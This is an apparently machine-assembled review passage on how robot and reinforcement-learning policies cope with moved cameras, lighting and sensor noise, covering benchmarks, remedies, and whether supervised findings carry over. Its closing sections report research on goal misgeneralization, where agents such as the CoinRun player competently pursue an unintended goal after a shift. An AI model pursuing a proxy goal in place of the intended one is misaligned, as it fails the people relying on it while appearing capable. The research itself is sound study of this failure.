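This choice also affects conclusions about what researchers have tested. Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 selected studies and found none that changed the observation mechanism. But at least one of those studies changed the background colours that an agent saw, a change that Chen and colleagues would put in the same category as a moved camera.

Chen and colleagues found that the kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict which kind it handled best. For instance, ATLA-SA trains a policy against deliberately altered observations, but among the methods that learn by interacting with the environment, it had the best results for altered actions as well as for altered observations.

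## Changed cameras in reinforcement learning and robot control

Moving a camera does not change the label a recognizer should give an object, but it can change the movement a robot arm should make. If someone turns an overhead camera by 90 degrees, for example, a picture that used to require a forward reach now requires a sideways one. Viewpoint shift is therefore a form of concept shift for a policy that turns pixels into movements.

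Sensor shift usually does not change the correct action. A mug in a darker or grainier picture is still in the same place, so the arm should make the same movement, unless the picture is too poor to show the mug. A wider lens is an exception because it changes where the mug appears in the picture.

### Two coordinate systems

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, trace the problem to a mismatch of coordinates. A picture shows where things are relative to the camera, but most policies output movements relative to the robot's base. The two are related by

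movement for the robot = R · movement as seen from the camera,

where R is the rotation between the camera and the base. The policy doesn't receive R as an input. With a fixed camera R is constant, so training can build it into the network's parameters, where it becomes wrong as soon as the camera turns. If the camera turns by 15 degrees, an uncorrected reach of 40 centimetres ends about 10 centimetres from the mug.

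A robot could correct this error by taking new pictures as it moves. If it took one after every small step and had no other fault, it would curve towards the mug and travel only about 4% further than in a straight line. Real policies do much worse. Li and colleagues report that π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 65.3% of simulated tasks with the camera used in training and 6.3% after a 15-degree rotation. The rotated coordinates are probably not the only cause. The new pictures also look unfamiliar to the network, and a policy that has memorized where objects usually are will not correct its aim as it approaches.

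A picture often also shows part of the robot, which can reveal where the camera is. One policy could then be right for both cameras, so the error λ of the best common policy would be small. But training with a single fixed camera does not require the network to learn that policy.

### Agents trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually study changed cameras through zero-shot tests in simulation. The Distracting Control Suite was an early benchmark for these tests. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote that the suite had two kinds of visual change but lacked diversity and complexity, and they warned that researchers risked tuning their methods to such benchmarks.

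Their own benchmark covers walking robots, driving, indoor navigation, robot arms and a simulated hand called Adroit. They tested changed cameras on three of the hand's tasks, which involve a door, a hammer and a pen. The hard version makes large changes to the camera's position, angle and field of view. The table shows success rates in per cent compiled by Wibowo and colleagues, who estimated the training figures from published graphs.

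| Method | How it prepares for new pictures | Training conditions | New colours, hard | New camera view, easy | New camera view, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | Learns which pixels matter for the decision | 89 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| PIE-G | Uses a network pretrained on ImageNet | 86 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SRM | Trains on pictures with some spatial frequencies removed | 67 | 37 | 61 | 13 |
| SVEA | Trains on altered pictures alongside unaltered ones | 51 | 23 | 42 | 10 |
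| CURL | Learns to match altered copies of a picture | 86 | 1 | 61 | 23 |
| VRL3 | Only shifts the pictures slightly at random | 90 | 0 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G was the most robust to new colours, losing about 30% of its training success rate. It lost 35% when a video played in the background and 81% after a large camera change. SGQN lost 64% with new colours, 64% with a video background and 43% with the large camera change. VRL3 and CURL failed almost completely with new colours but did slightly better than PIE-G with the large camera change. A developer who chose a method by its results on new colours would therefore pick PIE-G, which succeeded in only about one attempt in six after the large camera change.

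The "hard" settings for colours and cameras don't represent equal amounts of change, so these figures don't show that cameras are harder in general. The reversal between PIE-G and SGQN doesn't depend on the two settings involving equal change. Each result averages five training runs, and the small differences among the five weaker methods in the last column could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues think SGQN did well because its emphasis on important pixels makes the agent more aware of the shapes and relative positions of objects, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The methods all build on VRL3, which learns partly from human demonstrations, so these results don't come from trial and error alone.

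### Robot policies trained from demonstrations

Most recent studies of changed cameras use robot policies that learned by imitation. Vision-language-action models receive pictures and a written instruction and output arm movements. Developers typically build them by further training a large pretrained model on recorded demonstrations.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, after changing one thing at a time. To change the camera, they moved it up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models.

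| Model | Original conditions | Camera moved | Light changed | Blur or fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered performance by an average of 62 percentage points, about as much as starting the arm in a new pose (60). Blur and fog lowered it by 40 points, and changes in lighting by 30. The contrast was clearest for π0, which lost 78 points when the camera moved but only 15 under blur and fog.

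RIPT-VLA is the only model in the group trained with reinforcement learning. It is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that was trained further by practising the tasks, with a reward for each success. When the camera was moved, it did no better than OpenVLA-OFT. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the argument about coordinates, because practising with a fixed camera still doesn't teach a policy how R can vary.

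The first two rows show how much a second camera on the robot's wrist can help. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that watches the scene, so the wrist camera still supplied familiar pictures. When they replaced the scene camera's picture with a black frame, the models they tested still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks using the wrist camera alone. Scores that include a wrist camera therefore overstate how well a model copes with a moved scene camera. The wrist camera can also be a weak point. *LIBERO-Plus* never moves it, but *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, reports that policies tolerated changes to the scene camera better than changes to the wrist camera. Most tasks succeeded only when the wrist camera stayed close to its usual pose.

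The benchmark has 10,030 test tasks, 1,599 of them with a moved camera. *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), a later edition, reports that tasks were removed if all or most of the baseline models could solve them. This makes it easier to tell good models apart, but the scores can no longer be used to estimate how often an accidental knock to the camera would cause a failure.

Fei and colleagues also trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new demonstrations varied the camera but not the arm's starting pose, and the success rate with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As with CLIP and sketches, the model improved most on the kind of change that its training data included.

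A model can score well overall and still do poorly when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that completed 87.8% of the benchmark's tasks, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5, the successor to π0. Its gains were clearest for new starting poses, reworded instructions and noisy images, and the paper concludes that the method does not solve viewpoint shift by itself.

### Two views of the same moment

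Varied demonstrations show a policy many camera positions, but they don't tell it that two different pictures can call for the same movement. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, added this information in training:

1. Take a moment from a recorded demonstration and restore the simulator to exactly that state.
2. Render it once from the usual camera position and once from a different one.
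3. Train the policy to produce the demonstrated movement from either picture.
4. Add a penalty when its outputs for the two pictures differ.

The model, π0.5, produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step. The penalty compares the adjustments it proposes for the two pictures. Let v₀ and v₁ be these outputs and u the correct adjustment. Ordinary training minimizes

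½ (|v₀ − u|² + |v₁ − u|²) = |m − u|² + |d|²,

where m is the average of the two outputs and d is half their difference. Ordinary training on pairs therefore already discourages disagreement. The extra penalty adds to the weight on |d|² and leaves the target unchanged. In these experiments it raised the weight from 1 to about 2.8.

The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO with the usual camera and on the camera tasks of *LIBERO-Plus*.

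| Further training of π0.5 | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the usual camera | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Varied demonstrations from *LIBERO-Plus* | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Paired views, no penalty | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Paired views with the penalty | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Paired views, penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative to compare, because only the penalty differs. The gap of 7.4 points appeared in all three training runs. The last row rules out the possibility that any smoothing of the outputs would help. In that row, the penalty compared pictures of different moments, which pushes the policy towards making the same movement everywhere. Huang and colleagues hid the wrist camera's pictures throughout, so these scores are not comparable with other results on the benchmark.

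In these runs, the training and test cameras came from the same range of positions. When Huang and colleagues restricted the training range, the penalty still helped outside it for changes in the camera's horizontal angle, distance and rotation, but did harm for changes in height. In both training runs, the policy trained with the penalty on views at elevations of 0 and 8 degrees did worse at 15 degrees than the one trained without it. With the restricted range, the penalty also lowered success with the usual camera.

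On a real robot, three synchronized cameras recorded the demonstrations, providing matching pictures of each moment. At three new camera positions, success rose from 48 of 90 attempts (53.3%) without the penalty to 67 of 90 (74.4%) with it. At the familiar positions, the two policies performed about equally well, with 80 and 79 successes. The gain at new positions varied across the three tasks. With the penalty, the robot closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts, but took headphones off a stand in only 14 of 30, up from 5. Some of the new views hid the thin headband, and agreement between views cannot supply a detail missing from the current picture.

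### Remedies and their requirements

Remedies for a moved camera differ in what data a developer must collect for training and what the developer must know about the camera in use.

| Remedy | Needed for training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized cameras in simulation | A simulator that can render the task | Nothing extra |
| Paired views with a penalty | Two pictures of the same moment | Nothing extra |
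| Synthesized views (OC-VLA++) | One calibrated camera and a network that estimates depth | The camera's angle relative to the robot |
| Supplied camera coordinates (VersaCamVLA) | Pictures from calibrated cameras | Each camera's position, angle and lens parameters |
| Calibration-free prediction (CamVLA) | Demonstrations from several calibrated cameras | Nothing extra |

Randomizing the camera's position and angle is a form of domain randomization, which dates to 2017 work by Tobin, Fong and colleagues on moving neural networks from simulation to the real world. Varying the camera this way resembles altering a classifier's training images, but it needs a simulator because cropping or recolouring an existing image cannot show the scene from another viewpoint.

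Training with a few fixed camera positions may not provide enough variety. Li and colleagues trained π0 with simulated cameras placed every 15 degrees around half a circle, then tested it at angles in between, never more than 5 degrees from a training camera. It completed 33.2% of the tasks. Huang and colleagues' policy without the penalty reached 79.8% after training on about 339,000 pairs with many different camera positions. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the number of camera positions.

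Developers who have recordings from only one camera can synthesize other views. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *OC-VLA++*, used a pretrained network to estimate the depth of every pixel, then shifted the resulting points to imitate a camera moved by up to 15 centimetres and turned by up to 10 degrees. Their policy outputs movements in the camera's coordinates and is penalized when its outputs for the real and synthetic pictures differ after conversion to the robot's coordinates. At the largest of four camera shifts, it succeeded in 48.3% of attempts on a real robot, compared with 40.8% for a policy with camera coordinates but no synthetic views and 31.7% for one with ordinary robot coordinates. With 120 attempts per policy, the difference between the first two is only slightly larger than its standard error, though a second model showed a similar gain (43.3% against 37.5%). With the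 camera in its training position, the synthetic views made no difference.

Another option is to give the policy information about where its cameras are. In *VersaCamVLA*, by Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), an additional network receives each picture and the direction of the light ray that reaches each part of it. The network learns to predict the views from other cameras, including the wrist camera, whose constant movement already supplies many viewpoints. It produces a summary of the scene that has the same length however many cameras there are, and π0.5 receives this summary alongside the ordinary pictures. In simulation, moving the cameras lowered VersaCamVLA's success rate from 53.4% to 52.6%, and that of π0.5 alone from 48.9% to 32.9%. On a real robot with a camera at an unseen position, VersaCamVLA succeeded in 58.3% of trials and π0.5 alone in 13.3%. VersaCamVLA's real-robot score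 was higher at the unseen position than at the familiar one (53.3%), which suggests that chance noticeably affects these figures.

If the camera is knocked, supplied coordinates don't help unless someone measures its position again. Li and colleagues therefore designed CamVLA to estimate the camera's orientation from the picture. One part of the network predicts the movement as seen from the camera, another predicts the camera's orientation, R, and the software multiplies the two. Because the output is a displacement rather than a destination, an error in the camera's estimated position doesn't affect the movement, but an error in its angle does. In a simulated test with camera angles between those used in training, CamVLA raised π0's success rate from 33.2% to 51.4%.

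On a real robot, CamVLA succeeded more often than ordinary π0, but a 15-degree camera shift reduced both success rates by similar amounts. CamVLA fell from 79.0% to 29.3%, a loss of 50 percentage points, and π0 fell from 63.3% to 16.0%, a loss of 47. With a different base model, GR00T N1.7, CamVLA lost 48 points and the ordinary version lost 50. Users still benefit from CamVLA's higher success rate, but these results are clearer evidence of a better policy than of a more robust one.

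The studies used different robots, tasks and camera movements, so comparing their scores doesn't show which remedy works best. The choice of remedy depends more on whether the camera will stay where someone measured it. A factory with fixed mounts can supply accurate camera coordinates, but a household robot whose owner may bump the camera needs a remedy that requires nothing extra during use.

### Exposure, noise and new devices

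Few studies have measured sensor shift in trained policies, and none of the experiments described here replaced one model of camera with another. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest simulated test. It converted a simulator's pictures back into approximate raw sensor readings, then varied exposure, noise, colour, tone and the number of brightness levels one at a time. Exposure affected the performance of the vision-language-action models most, and the number of brightness levels affected it least. The models still worked well with only eight levels.

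They also changed the light in the simulated scene while keeping the image processing fixed. The table gives π0.5's success rate on LIBERO in per cent. For the last column, they added a small network to the same policy to adjust exposure, colour and tone, and trained this network on demonstrations replayed under altered light.

| Light | Fixed processing | Adaptive processing |
|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 3.6 | 38.7 |
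| Dark | 59.6 | 89.2 |
| Normal | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| Bright | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| Very bright | 21.8 | 66.7 |

The policy's parameters were the same in both columns, so a large part of the failure came from how the camera turned light into a picture. This agrees with the recognition experiments in which a better exposure recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fixed processing is a harsh test because real cameras usually adjust to the light.

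A small experiment on a real arm suggests how much that adjustment can do. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies to put a green ball in a basket and tested them in a normally lit room and a dim one. The light fell from 519 to 45 lux, but successes fell only from 20 of 40 to 19 of 40. The pictures' average brightness dropped by 3% for the camera in front of the robot and 19% for the one on its wrist. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which probably compensated for most of the change. Cowling ran no test with the exposure locked, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies would handle dark pictures. It is also too small to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate. When Cowling accidentally repeated ten attempts with one policy, the policy again succeeded seven times, but the outcome matched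 the first run for only six of the ten ball positions.

Noise can be more damaging than dim light. Liu and colleagues found that the vision-language-action models tolerated mild noise but deteriorated quickly at moderate levels. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which changes conditions partway through a task, one policy's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when noise began, while another's fell most when the camera moved. Changes in lighting caused comparatively small losses. In *LIBERO-Plus*, "noise" means blur, fog and the distortion of textured glass, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of grain from a cheap sensor.

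Wibowo and colleagues cite a test in which random noise in a simulated running robot's observations cut its return by 84%, while noise of the same numerical size in its actions cut it by 34%. The agent receives measurements of its joints and speed instead of pictures, so the result shows that noisy observations can ruin a trained policy, but not how much camera noise would matter.

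## Which supervised findings carry over to reinforcement learning

A developer who wants a robot to cope with a new camera will find much more research on recognizers than on agents. Applying the recognition results to the robot relies on four premises:

1. A changed camera is the same kind of shift for a policy as for a classifier.
2. Measures of robustness from supervised learning predict an agent's return after a shift.
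3. What makes a classifier more robust also makes a policy more robust.
4. A system that fails after a shift fails because it has become less competent.

If all four premises held, the developer could choose the robot's vision network by its results on labelled pictures, prepare it with remedies that work for classifiers, and expect any failure to look like clumsiness. Most experiments that test the last three premises change colours, textures, objects or the rules of a game, so their results may not extend to a changed camera.

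### Is it the same kind of shift?

Sensor shift usually changes neither the correct label nor the correct movement. Viewpoint shift also leaves the label unchanged, but it can change the correct movement. A classifier can therefore discard the mug's position in the image and the camera's angle, but a policy must use both to choose which direction to reach.

An agent's errors can also compound over a long task, or the agent can correct them as it goes, so the accuracy a classifier loses with a new camera is a poor guide to how much return an agent will lose. It is reasonable to apply supervised findings to the effect of a sensor shift on a single decision, but not to viewpoint shift or to the size of the loss over a whole task.

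### Do supervised measures predict an agent's return?

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues tested this with a three-jointed robot finger that touches or pushes a cube on a bowl-shaped stage (*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, 2022).

1. They trained 240 encoders on simulated pictures of the stage, with cubes in eight colours. Each encoder compresses a picture into ten numbers, from which another network tries to reconstruct it.
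2. They froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train 11,520 policies on top of them. The policies saw cubes in only four of the colours.
3. For each encoder, they trained small networks to read facts such as the cube's position and the finger's joint angles from the ten numbers. They then measured the errors of these networks on pictures unlike their training data.
4. They checked whether encoders with small errors in step 3 also gave policies that earned high rewards after a similar shift.

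Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning and takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a policy to reach the cube. The table shows which measures predicted the reward for reaching a cube in a new colour.

| Measure | Colour new to the policy only | Colour new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's reward in training conditions | Yes | No |
| Encoder's reconstruction error on familiar pictures | Yes | No |
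| Small networks' error under the same shift | Yes | Yes, more strongly |

In object recognition, accuracy on familiar pictures often predicts accuracy on shifted ones. In the reinforcement learning experiments, performance in training conditions no longer predicted performance under shift once the inputs were new to the encoder. One reason may be that nearly all the policies learned to reach the cube almost perfectly, so their training performance varied little. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same small differences did predict the reward under the milder shift.

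The small networks' errors also predicted success on the real robot. Träuble and colleagues ran 960 of the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, and errors on real pictures predicted success especially well. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders had done well on real pictures and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. This test included no low-scoring policies, so the correlation across the 960 is better evidence that the errors predict success. Moving from a simulator to a real camera involves a sensor shift, but much else in the picture changes as well.

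Developers often start from a vision model that someone else has trained. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 such models in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, using ten simulated tasks such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They froze each model, trained policies on top of it by imitation, and then changed the lighting or textures or added distracting objects. Three families of models had been built for robot control. Some of these models did very well in training conditions, but the best of them ranked only seventh overall.

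ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, two measures that recognition researchers commonly use, predicted little about the success of vision transformers after the shift. Vision transformers are networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how much attention to give each one. Shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape instead of texture, looked more promising for the older ResNet design. Success in training conditions was a better predictor, but there were exceptions. One model's average success rate fell from 39.9% in training conditions to 6.6% after the shift.

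The best predictor for vision transformers was how well their attention outlined objects, which nobody had trained them to do. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. If a model attends to 100 pixels, a mug covers 80 and the two regions share 60, the index is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5.

They also compared two models on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver after its position and the lighting had changed. The model with the better outlines succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, and the model built for control succeeded in none. Two equally good models would differ this much by chance about 9% of the time. The two models also differed in ways other than their outlines.

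Both successful predictors reflect whether a network can locate an object. In the experiments with the finger, most of the correlation came from how well the small networks located the cube. ImageNet accuracy measures whether a network can identify an object, which may explain why it was less useful for choosing a robot's vision model.

Supervised findings carry over to reinforcement learning in part. A supervised test can predict an agent's return if it measures something the policy needs and includes a similar shift, but standard scores on familiar images are unreliable predictors. Neither study moved the camera between training and testing, so it is unknown whether such tests predict return when the viewpoint changes.

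### Does what helps a classifier help a policy?

Varied training data helps in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Träuble and colleagues found that adding noise to the encoders' training pictures made the policies more robust to strong shifts, including the move to the real robot. Earlier work on the same setup had found the same benefit for supervised prediction. In the imitation experiments, pretrained models trained on more heavily altered pictures tended to do better after a shift, and the degree of alteration seemed to matter more than whether their training had used labels.

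More data, or data that looked more relevant, was not enough to make models robust to new lighting and textures. Some models built for control had been trained on millions of video frames of people handling objects, yet models trained on the smaller ImageNet collection often performed better under these changes. As in the tests with moved cameras, the training data has to include the kind of change that the system will encounter.

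There is less evidence on invariance. Invariant risk minimization has helped classifiers mainly when a shortcut's correlation with the label reversed in the test. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such methods might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not try them. The closest success in robotics is with policies trained by imitation, which improved when they were penalized for giving different outputs for two views of the same moment.

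The benefit of disentanglement did not carry over from supervised learning. An encoder is "disentangled" if each number it outputs describes one fact about the scene, such as the cube's colour. Earlier work had found that disentanglement helped simple predictors under mild shifts. For the policies that reached for the cube, Träuble and colleagues found only a weak link between disentanglement and robustness, and the link disappeared when they compared equally informative encoders.

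### Training somewhere easier

Labelled pictures from the target camera are usually the best training data for a classifier, but an agent may sometimes learn more in an environment other than the one where it will work. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors, without wind, before playing outside.

Researchers built 60 versions of the games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added random noise to the transition probabilities, so that a move could occasionally lead to a position that the normal rules don't allow. They then tested two agents in each noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the original. In several cases the agent trained in the original scored higher. The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that could teleport.

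The best possible policy for a noisy game is by definition at least as good in that game as any other, so the effect must come from how the agents learn, perhaps because noise makes it harder to tell which actions lead to which results. Bono and colleagues also found that the agent from the original game tended to do better when both agents had tried mostly the same actions in the same situations, and worse when their experience differed more.

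This is weak evidence about cameras because the agents read the positions of the game pieces directly, and the change affected what happened after an action, not what the agent saw. Most of the agents also stored what they had learned in a table instead of a neural network. A robot might similarly learn faster from clean pictures before it has to use a grainy camera, but these experiments did not test that.

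### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning might itself help models cope with visual change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of correct answers), using a model that takes pictures and text as input.

In one task, the model saw four playing cards and had to combine their numbers to make 24. It was trained on black suits and tested on red ones. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. In the other task, the model learned to follow walking directions in New York and was then tested in cities around the world. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate in those cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

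The title's claim is broader than the card game results support. Supervised fine-tuning also did worse than reinforcement learning on the kind of cards used in training, and ten runs with other settings did not fix this. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model mostly learned the text of the arithmetic and learned too little about reading the cards. Part of the gap on red cards may therefore come from poor training rather than a difference in robustness.

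Robot experiments give a less favourable result for visual change. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model in simulation to put objects on a plate. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations produced by a motion planner. The other learned by trial and error, with rewards for grasping and placing the object. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last two columns show what share of its original success rate each version kept.

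| What changed | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, share kept | Reinforcement, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1 | 93.8 | | |
| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 92 | 90 |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 71 | 67 |
| Strong texture over the whole picture | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65 | 71 |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58 | 76 |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 43 | 85 |
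| Object moved during the task | 28.6 | 74.5 | 37 | 79 |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher success rate in every row. But under the three visual changes, both versions lost about the same share of their success. The large differences in robustness appeared when an object or the arm was in an unexpected position. The planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps to recover from, whereas the agent that practised had experienced many. This fits the theory of compounding errors.

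Liu and colleagues suspect that neither method made the model robust to visual changes beyond those in its training pictures, which showed 16 different tables. A replication, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), produced a stronger supervised version, but reinforcement learning still performed clearly better in both familiar and changed conditions.

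*π_RL* (2025) reports a similar limit for π0.5. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate by 127% in training conditions and by 74% under visual change, both relative to the starting level. To save computation, the developers had frozen the part of the model that interprets pictures, which probably limited how well it could adapt to new textures and backgrounds. In the card game, by contrast, reinforcement learning made the model better at reading the cards. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve vision when misreading pictures lowers the model's reward and training can change the part that interprets them.

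None of these comparisons involved moving the camera. In the one earlier comparison that did, a robot model with extra reinforcement learning showed no advantage. The premise again holds in part. Varied data helps policies as well as classifiers, but the benefit of invariant risk minimization for agents is untested. Practice improves a robot's recovery from mistakes more clearly than its robustness to new images.

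### Does failure mean incompetence?

Langosco and colleagues showed that after a distribution shift, an agent can still act capably but appear to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They call this goal misgeneralization. It may be harder to recognize than the failure of a robot that freezes or drops things after a camera change.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

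The agent had trained on levels with many different layouts, but the coin's position had never varied. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and doing so in more levels helped further.

The researchers also made the wall at the end of the level permeable to find out what the agent was pursuing. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The coin still had some influence on the agent. Even when the coin was never placed randomly in training, the agent missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

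### A formal definition

The definition compares two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. One treats the policy as an "agent" that is trying to maximize some reward function R. The other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule d. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by a prior probability η:

p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over reward functions R,

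p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over rules d.

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test but its trajectories τ are, on average, more probable under a model of an agent pursuing a goal, p_agent(τ), than under a model of a device that maps inputs to outputs without a goal, p_device(τ). Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal the policy might be pursuing. If the goal is represented by a reward function R, this probability is proportional to η(R) · p(τ | R), where η(R) is the prior probability of R.

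Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid. One policy walked efficiently to the place where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. The probability was 7% for another policy, which had memorized a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it depends on a prior over goals that is hard to choose.

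### Shortcuts with skills attached

Goal misgeneralization resembles a classifier's use of shortcuts. The right-hand end of the level predicted the reward in CoinRun, just as traces of a phone camera can predict the label "mug", and in both cases the correlation no longer held in the test. Langosco and colleagues think the distinction between goals and capabilities is clearer in reinforcement learning, because the theory already separates the reward function from the way the environment responds to actions. An agent's goal roughly corresponds to the reward function, and its capabilities to knowing how the environment responds. A classifier has a single function from pictures to labels, so it is hard to tell how much of an error is due to a lack of capability.

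The distinction can also apply outside reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure more broadly, as one where the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits a different goal. One example is a language model that had seen ten worked problems, each of which involved asking the user for two unknown numbers. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

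They also describe an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to follow an expert to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers flipped its observations vertically, much as an upside-down camera would, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe its own rewards. This was worse than getting stuck, because it would have lost no points by standing still.

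### Wrong goal or ambiguous training?

CoinRun's training rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, so one could say that the agent learned its task and the researchers then changed it. It is also unclear if the agent has a goal. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, points out that researchers observed only behaviour in these experiments, and that the behaviour might come from a simple habit. Hadshar also notes that the examples come from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and had caused no known harm in real use.

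One reply is that the behaviour matters whatever produces it. A robot that skilfully carries the wrong object to the wrong room causes the same trouble whether it has an inner goal or a habit, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not require an inner goal. Developers also can't remove every ambiguity from training, because they don't know which features that occur together in training will later occur separately.

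Agents can learn the wrong goal even when training distinguishes it from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region around the top right corner of a maze. When the region was larger than a single square, going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese, so the training distinguished finding the cheese from reaching the corner. The agents still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

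Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters. It could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned a reward. In its 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. The training rewards were enough to show that shields mattered only as protection, but the agent could do well without learning this. Training on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem.

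These replies make a good case that competent failure occurs in simple games, but they don't establish how common it is in deployed systems or that a new camera would cause it. One maze experiment suggests how a camera might. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. If a robot also identifies its target mainly by colour, a camera with a different colour balance could send it straight to the wrong mug. The premise therefore holds only in part. Flipped observations made one agent incompetent, but other shifts left agents' skills intact, and no one has tested whether a realistic camera change can also leave them intact.
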